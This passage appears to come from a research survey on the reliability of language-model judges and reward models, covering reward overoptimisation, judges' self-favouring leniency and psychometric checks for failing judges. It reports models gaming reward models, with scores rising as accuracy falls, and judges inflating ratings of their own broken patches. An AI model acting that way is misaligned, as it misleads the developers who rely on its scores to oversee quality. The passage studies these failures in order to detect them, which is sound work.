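A milder version occurs when new language models replace old ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to an olympiad-style mathematics problem. They trained some judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

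Unfamiliarity with the answers probably explains at least part of the loss in accuracy. If the only difference were that newer models' mistakes are harder to spot, the judges trained on newer answers should have found the older answers easier to judge, but eight of the nine were less accurate on them. The next table shows the results of training judges to prefer correct judgements to incorrect ones.

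| Judge | Old training, newer answers compared with older | Gain on newer answers from training on them | Change on older answers from the same switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Mistral 24B | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |

Judges trained on newer answers did much better on those answers and usually only slightly worse on older ones. Continuing to train the old judges on newer answers also worked, and reduced the losses in the first column to between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points.

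These were generative judges, and nobody had trained the newer models to score well with them. But training a language model on a reward model's scores pushes it toward answers that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Misleading appeal | Reward |
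|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times the misleading appeal. Before training, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, because the third answer is rare. A developer who validated the reward model on ordinary answers would conclude that it worked very well. But a language model that learned to maximise the reward would always write the third answer. The average reward would rise from 0.55 to 0.64, while the average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

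Recent training runs show similar patterns:

- In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved until about step 240, when its score on a separate, trusted test peaked at 31.2%. The training measure then climbed from about 60% to 72%, while the trusted score fell by roughly 3 points. In a second experiment on science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak.
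- In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. After the full training run, 141 of 320 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.
- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. That reward was a formula that gave partial credit, so the problem isn't limited to learned reward models.

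*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes conditions under which quality improves throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The same reward model can also have different effects when used for training and when used to select answers. Zhang and colleagues tested existing reward models on prompts unlike their training data and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. With one reward model, quality rose during training but fell when they used it to pick the best of more and more answers. With another, quality fell during training but rose slightly with selection. The larger reward model can also make mistakes, so these results are less certain than those checked against correct answers.

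According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, updating the reward model with human feedback on the latest answers slows the decline, but each further update helps less.

### Systems built to please the judge

Answers can adapt to a judge even if nobody uses its scores as training rewards. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues this about systems that search documents and write answers from them. Researchers first check a judge against human ratings of existing systems. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. People confirm that this improves the systems, so more developers do the same.

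But the researchers checked the judge on systems that did not contain such judges. As more systems include them, a system's score increasingly reflects how well it predicts the judge's decisions. Dietz compares this to declaring the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword search method, to be the relevant documents. BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of how good it is.

Dietz adds that a judge can distinguish systems only by differences it detects. Once the best systems satisfy everything the judge checks, their scores bunch together, even if people could still tell the systems apart. This pattern would look like leniency with little variation in scores.

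Dietz argues that using several judges or varying their prompts doesn't solve the problem, because developers can build the same safeguards into their systems. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plainer account of the argument, notes that judges from different companies share much of their training data and that rewording a prompt doesn't change the judge's underlying preferences. Dietz therefore recommends checking the judge against new human ratings of the current systems in every round of evaluation.

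Dietz doesn't measure how far this process has gone. The claim that no safeguard on the judge's side can last also seems too strong, since a hidden judge is harder to imitate than a public one. Human ratings can be imitated too, because a reward model is an attempt to build human preferences into a machine. New human ratings help because developers can't have trained on them yet. If the judge's scores rise and new human ratings of the current systems rise with them, the systems have improved, but if only the scores rise, the systems have probably adapted to the judge.

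## How much signal is lost and whether consistency and fit checks notice

New human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers want to detect a failing judge from its scores alone. They can have the judge score the same work twice, compare its scores with those of other judges, or test how well its scores fit a statistical model. Examiners developed these checks for people who mark imperfectly but keep marking. A model that has stopped judging the work may still pass them, and the damage can be large before anyone notices.

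### When some scores mean nothing

Suppose a judge does its job on most items, but on a share *p* of them gives a score unrelated to quality. To keep the case simple, these stray scores fall on items at random and have the same average and spread as the rest. On average, the stray scores add nothing to the top of Pearson's formula and leave the bottom unchanged, so a correlation of *r* falls to

$$r' = (1-p)\,r$$

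A judge that compares two answers picks the better one with probability *a* when it is working and with probability 1/2 when it isn't. Its accuracy becomes

$$a' = (1-p)\,a + \frac{p}{2}$$

| Share of stray scores | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 86% |
| 30% | 0.56 | 78% |

The second formula also gives the AUROC of a judge that scores items one at a time. Each pair then has two chances to include a stray score, but this is exactly offset by the information that remains when only one score is stray, since good items tend to score above a random score and bad items below it.

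The loss also depends on what score the judge gives when it isn't judging. If it gives its own average score in 10% of cases, the correlation falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. If it gives full marks in those cases, and full marks are two standard deviations above its average, the correlation falls to 0.64.

If the best of the 12 essay graders audited in *LLM Judges as Raters* had stopped judging a tenth of the essays, its correlation with the human scores would have fallen from 0.56 to about 0.50. That drop is easy to miss because 0.50 is still within the panel's normal range.

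### Leniency towards bad work

Two judges can be equally lenient on average and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose half the items are good, half are bad, and the pass mark is 6. A sound judge's scores average 7 for good items and 5 for bad ones, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. One lenient judge adds half a point to every score. Another adds a full point to bad items and nothing to good ones, so its average leniency is also half a point.

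| Judge | AUROC | Bad items passed | Good items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
| Half a point extra for all | 0.92 | 31% | 7% |
| One point extra for bad items | 0.76 | 50% | 16% |
| Half a point extra for all, corrected | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
| One point extra for bad items, corrected | 0.76 | 31% | 31% |

The correction subtracts half a point, the average leniency that a developer would measure on an anchor set. This fully corrects the first lenient judge's scores. The second judge still passes 31% of the bad items and now fails 31% of the good ones, because its leniency has halved the gap between the two groups, and subtracting a constant cannot restore that gap.

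Real judges sometimes inflate scores more for weak work than for strong work. Khullar and colleagues found that models raised their ratings more for their own broken patches than for their own working ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-statement checklists. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the statements they lacked, but overlooked only 0.1% of those they contained. At those rates, an answer with two of the ten statements gains about 0.8 of a mark, while an answer with eight gains about 0.2. Zhu assembled the answers from the checklist sentences and similar-looking false ones, so the rates may differ for ordinary writing.

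### Consistent scores and accurate scores

Generalizability theory divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. The analyst has several judges score the same work several times, then estimates how much of the variance (the standard deviation squared) comes from each source. The Portuguese scores in *LLM Judges as Raters* gave this division:

| Source | Share of variance | Meaning |
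|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Some essays score higher than others on the same topic, whoever marks them |
| Topic | 3.5% | Essays on some topics score higher |
| Grader | 16.7% | Some graders are harsher |
| Grader and topic | 1.0% | A grader is harsher on one topic |
| Grader and essay | 14.3% | A grader rates one essay unusually high or low |
| Repetition | 7.8% | A grader gives the same essay different scores |

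From these components the audit calculates dependability, a measure of how well a grader reproduces its own scores when it marks each essay *k* times and averages the results:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repetition}}/k}$$

With the panel's figures, dependability is 0.88 for a single score and 0.96 for the average of three. Nine of the 12 graders reached 0.80 with one score per essay, and the other three needed two scores.

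The formula omits severity and a grader's reaction to particular essays because neither changes when the same grader marks again. But a student might want to know whether a different grader would have given the same score. If the formula includes all the grader's contributions, the audit's components give 0.59 for one score from a randomly chosen grader. Unlimited repeat scores from that grader would raise the figure only to 0.64, while one score from each of three graders would raise it to 0.81.

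Repeated scoring also didn't bring the graders up to human accuracy. The audit compared each grader's typical distance from the human scores with the distance between two trained human raters. The best grader had a smaller error than the human raters on one of the four English tasks (2.63 points, compared with 2.74) and a larger error on the other three. On one of those three, its error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 for the humans.

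The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repetitions, depending on the grader. One grader gave identical scores every time at a temperature of 0. A developer can therefore raise a judge's dependability by lowering the temperature, without making any score more accurate.

Qwen 3 8B was both the most repeatable and the most biased of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992, meaning it almost always repeated its verdicts. But when it compared every pair of answers in both orders, the share of wins for the answer shown first was 19 percentage points from the 50% an unbiased judge would produce. Always preferring the same position makes verdicts easy to repeat. The paper recommends measuring position bias whenever test-retest reliability is above 0.95.

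The same paper warns that plain agreement flatters judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 84.9% of human preferences on one benchmark, but its kappa was only 0.51. The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third. That would give a kappa of

$$\frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.77$$

so chance explains less than half of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% excludes comparisons that people had called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. The warning is still a good one, but the size of the gap says as much about the handling of ties as about the judges.

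A repeated verdict may also have no stable reason behind it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges repeatedly check whether texts written for personnel departments followed their instructions. The judges repeated their yes-or-no verdicts more than 99% of the time. For instructions that required counting, such as a word limit, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of the runs, because the judges kept reporting different counts. The measure is strict, since it treats counts of 155 and 156 as different reasons even when the limit is 200. Still, the result suggests that the judges hadn't really counted, in which case their verdicts would vary on a text close to the limit.

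### Coefficients that depend on the work

A different way to test consistency is to reword the judge's instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to a prompt and treated each version like a question in an examination. Their graded response model gives the probability that work of quality θ receives at least score *k* under version *v* of the prompt:

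$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_v(\theta - \beta_{vk})}}$$

The threshold β is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving score *k* or higher, and γ is how sharply its scores respond to quality. Quality is the same for every version, so changes caused by the wording appear in β and γ. The Rasch model has no equivalent of γ.

Choi and colleagues then apply two tests before they compare a judge with people. The first looks at items with the same score, measures how much their estimated quality varies, and checks that this figure differs little between prompt versions (a coefficient of variation of no more than 0.10). The second is marginal reliability:

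$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the quality estimates}}{\text{variance of the quality estimates} + \text{average uncertainty}}$$

Here a judge needs at least 0.70. None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion. Detailed instructions generally made scores less sensitive to wording, and replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised marginal reliability.

The image judges had some of the highest marginal reliabilities, from 0.80 to 0.96, yet their scores barely correlated with human scores. They apparently ranked images consistently by something other than what people meant by quality. They also failed the wording test, so the full procedure would have rejected them, but a check of marginal reliability alone would have accepted them.

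Choi and colleagues interpret a low marginal reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the work varies in quality. If the average uncertainty is 0.2 and the variance of the quality estimates is 1, reliability is 0.83. If the same judge, with the same uncertainty, scores work of nearly equal quality and the variance is only 0.2, reliability falls to 0.50. In a likely example from the results, all seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether dialogue was understandable on a two-level scale. When every judge does badly on one criterion, the scale or the dialogues are a more likely cause than the judges.

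Zhu shows the same problem with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the parts of a test rank the people who take it. For the science answers, KR-20 was 0.5223 with Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 with the correct ones, so using it to evaluate the judge would give Claude and a perfect judge almost the same score. In simulations that kept Claude's overall error rate of 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

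Errors can raise KR-20. Claude's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made those answers look consistently good. If the errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. A judge that stopped reading some answers and credited them with every statement could therefore appear more reliable than one that made scattered mistakes.

Showing a judge the same answer twice, as if two models had written it, tests the judge in a way that doesn't depend on how varied the work is. The correct verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls the error of choosing a winner "dark current", after the faint signal a light sensor gives in the dark. Two judges, each tested with a neutral and a strict prompt, never chose a winner on 102 pairs.

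A judge that called every pair a tie would also pass, so Usami and colleagues added pairs in which one answer was known to be better. With the strict prompt, the two judges picked the better answer only 59% and 79% of the time, both below the study's threshold. Another judge passed both tests overall on 485 new items, even though with the strict prompt it picked the better answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested precise instruction following.

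### Infit, outfit and the cases that stay hard

Outfit, like infit, compares the residuals with the Rasch model's prediction. Let *x* be a rating, *E* its expected value, *V* the variance the model predicts for it, and *n* the number of ratings.

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum\frac{(x-E)^2}{V} \qquad\qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-E)^2}{\sum V}$$

Infit and outfit both have an expected value of about 1, and higher values mean that the ratings are more erratic than the model predicts. Outfit rises sharply when a rating differs from one the model predicted with high probability, while infit gives such ratings less weight.

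Suppose a judge has given 99 ordinary ratings, each with a squared residual of 0.5 and a predicted variance of 0.5. The next essay is excellent. The model's expected rating is 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a variance of 0.1, but the judge gives a 1. The squared residual is 8.41, which is 84 times the predicted variance. This one rating raises outfit from 1 to 1.83, but infit only to 1.17. Cong and colleagues use a conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5 for both statistics, so only outfit would flag this judge.

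In the audit of essay graders, infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Sunkavalli attributes this to a failed assumption of the Rasch model, which treats the five marks for an essay as separate pieces of evidence. The marks had more in common than the essay's overall quality could explain, as happens with halo. The audit therefore uses the model only descriptively.

Such low values make stray scores harder to find. Suppose the squared residuals of stray scores average four times the predicted variance, and ignore their effect on the model's estimates.

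| Share of stray scores | Infit, if normally 1.0 | Infit, if normally 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 1.90 | 1.48 |

The second judge's infit falls outside the conventional range when the judge is working properly, but within it when the judge ignores the essay 10% or even 30% of the time. A developer would do better to compare a judge's infit with its earlier values than with a fixed range.

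Residuals can also show which pieces of work are hard to judge. Cong and colleagues define the residual hardness of a summary on one criterion as the average size of the residuals over all the raters in a group:

$$H = \frac{1}{R}\sum |x - E|$$

Hardness is high if the ratings are far from what the statistical model predicts from quality, severity and the difficulty of the criterion. The hardness estimates from the 17 language model judges had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with those from people, compared with 0.37 for the quality estimates. The largest language models and the human experts agreed much more closely on quality, but their correlation for hardness was still 0.09. Removing raters with poor infit or outfit didn't help either.

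The mismatch between models and people depended on the criterion. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for models or people if its hardness was above that group's median. For factual consistency with the source article, 75% of cases were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. Models may find it harder to check facts against a long text, while people may disagree more about what makes a text coherent.

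A correlation of 0.09 probably exaggerates the difference, because hardness estimates from eight people, or from three experts, are very noisy. Hardness also measures disagreement more than error. If all 17 models overrate a summary by the same amount on every criterion, the summary gets a high quality estimate, the residuals stay small, and the case looks easy. A developer who sends only hard cases to people would therefore miss this error.

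Another check compares a judge's overall verdict with its own ratings on each criterion. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges rate pairs of answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. The five ratings left about 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A large unexplained share could mean that the judge reached its verdict in some way the rubric doesn't describe. But some of it may reflect good judging, because the prompt also told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, and a judge that did so would weigh the same ratings differently from one question to the next.

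### Five failures and what each check would show

The next table gives predictions of how the checks would respond to five kinds of role abandonment. These predictions come from reasoning about how the checks work, not from an experiment.

| Failure | Scoring the same work again | Infit and outfit | Comparison with other judges | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lapses | Less agreement | Outfit rises, infit may stay in range | Lower correlation | Repeated scoring |
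| Uniform leniency | No change | No change | Judge looks lenient | Severity estimate |
| Leniency towards own work | No change | Slight rise | Judge looks slightly lenient | Separate term for judge and author |
| Refusals | No change | No change | No change | Count of missing verdicts |
| Fault shared by every judge | No change | No change, or lower values | No change | Work of known quality |

Repeated scoring should be good at detecting random lapses. If lapses occur independently in each run, both scores for an item are genuine only with probability (1 − *p*)², and the correlation between two runs is multiplied by that factor. With *p* at 0.1, the judge's agreement with itself falls by 19%, while its correlation with quality falls by only 10%. This works only if the lapses affect different items in each run. If something in an essay causes the lapse, or if the judge runs at a temperature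 of 0, the same stray score may recur in every run and count as consistency. Rewording the prompt, as Choi and colleagues did, might then keep some of the lapses from recurring.

A judge that adds a point to every score to encourage everyone is easy to detect and correct. The Rasch model attributes the extra point to the judge's severity, so the residuals don't change. The exception is when scores reach the top of the scale. Bad work still gains the point but good work has no room for it, so the leniency is no longer uniform and does more harm, because it narrows the gap between good and bad work.

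A judge can favour its own work without much change in its average score or infit. Suppose a tenth of the items are the judge's own, each gets an extra point, and the statistical model predicts a score variance of 0.5. The judge's average rises by only a tenth of a point, and infit goes from 1 to about 1.2, well within the conventional range. Given independent estimates of quality, a separate term for each combination of judge and author would measure the extra point directly. But if the judge raises scores only for its bad work, the term averages over its good and bad work and understates the problem. In that case, the developer should also calculate AUROC separately for the judge's own work.

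A refusal leaves no score to check, so if a judge refuses the same items every time, its remaining scores can still be perfectly consistent and fit the model well. In Zhu's study, 30 of the 210 answers lacked a complete set of readable verdicts, and the released data don't include the reasons. With a pass mark of five statements out of ten, the judge's result was correct for 92.8% of the answers it scored, but for only 79.5% of all the answers if each missing result counts as an error. Some programs record missing results as if they were ordinary verdicts. Feuer and colleagues, for example, recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract an answer, so a refusal would have looked like a tie, though they reported how often extraction failed. Usami and colleagues don't evaluate a judge if more than 1% of its outputs are invalid.

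A bias that all the judges share can make a panel look more reliable. Suppose the variance due to real quality is 100, a shared liking for confident prose adds 50, and differences between judges add another 50. In generalizability theory, the first two both count as differences between essays, because every judge gives the confident essays higher scores. The estimated reliability is 150/200, or 0.75, although only half of the variance reflects quality. Averaging over more judges shrinks the last 50 toward zero and brings reliability close to 1, but the correlation between scores and quality cannot exceed the square root of 100/150, or about 0.82.

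Human scores can expose a fault that models share if people don't have it too. Sachdeva and Boudol set their scale using human ratings and found that all nine models gave high ratings on the overall hate speech question more readily than their general severity predicted. When they built a scale from the models' ratings alone, this shared tendency made it look as if the question itself easily drew high ratings.

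### Looking for a test of the checks

No published study seems to have introduced all five failures into a language model judge and then recorded which checks detected them. Researchers have done this for human raters. For example, Wolfe and colleagues simulated raters whose marking drifted.

Zhu's simulations come closest to testing this. They reverse a fixed share of correct verdicts at random, which resembles random lapses, and then calculate KR-20. With the most varied set of answers, reversing 5% of the verdicts lowered the coefficient by 0.04, and reversing 30% lowered it by 0.46. With no errors, changing how varied the answers were moved it by 0.72. KR-20 would therefore miss lapses that affect a small share of verdicts, and a developer could easily mistake lapses that affect a large share for a change in the answers being judged. The simulations don't cover repeated scoring, infit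 or outfit, or any of the other four failures.

A fuller test would take little work, because the audit's scores are public. A researcher could replace some of them with stray scores, add a point to others, delete the scores of the weakest essays, or give every grader the same preference for long essays, and then run each check at several rates of failure. Testing whether graders favour their own essays would need new data, because the audit includes no essays written by its graders. Edited scores may be easier to detect than real failures, so it would be worth repeating the test with judges whose prompts had made them leave their role.
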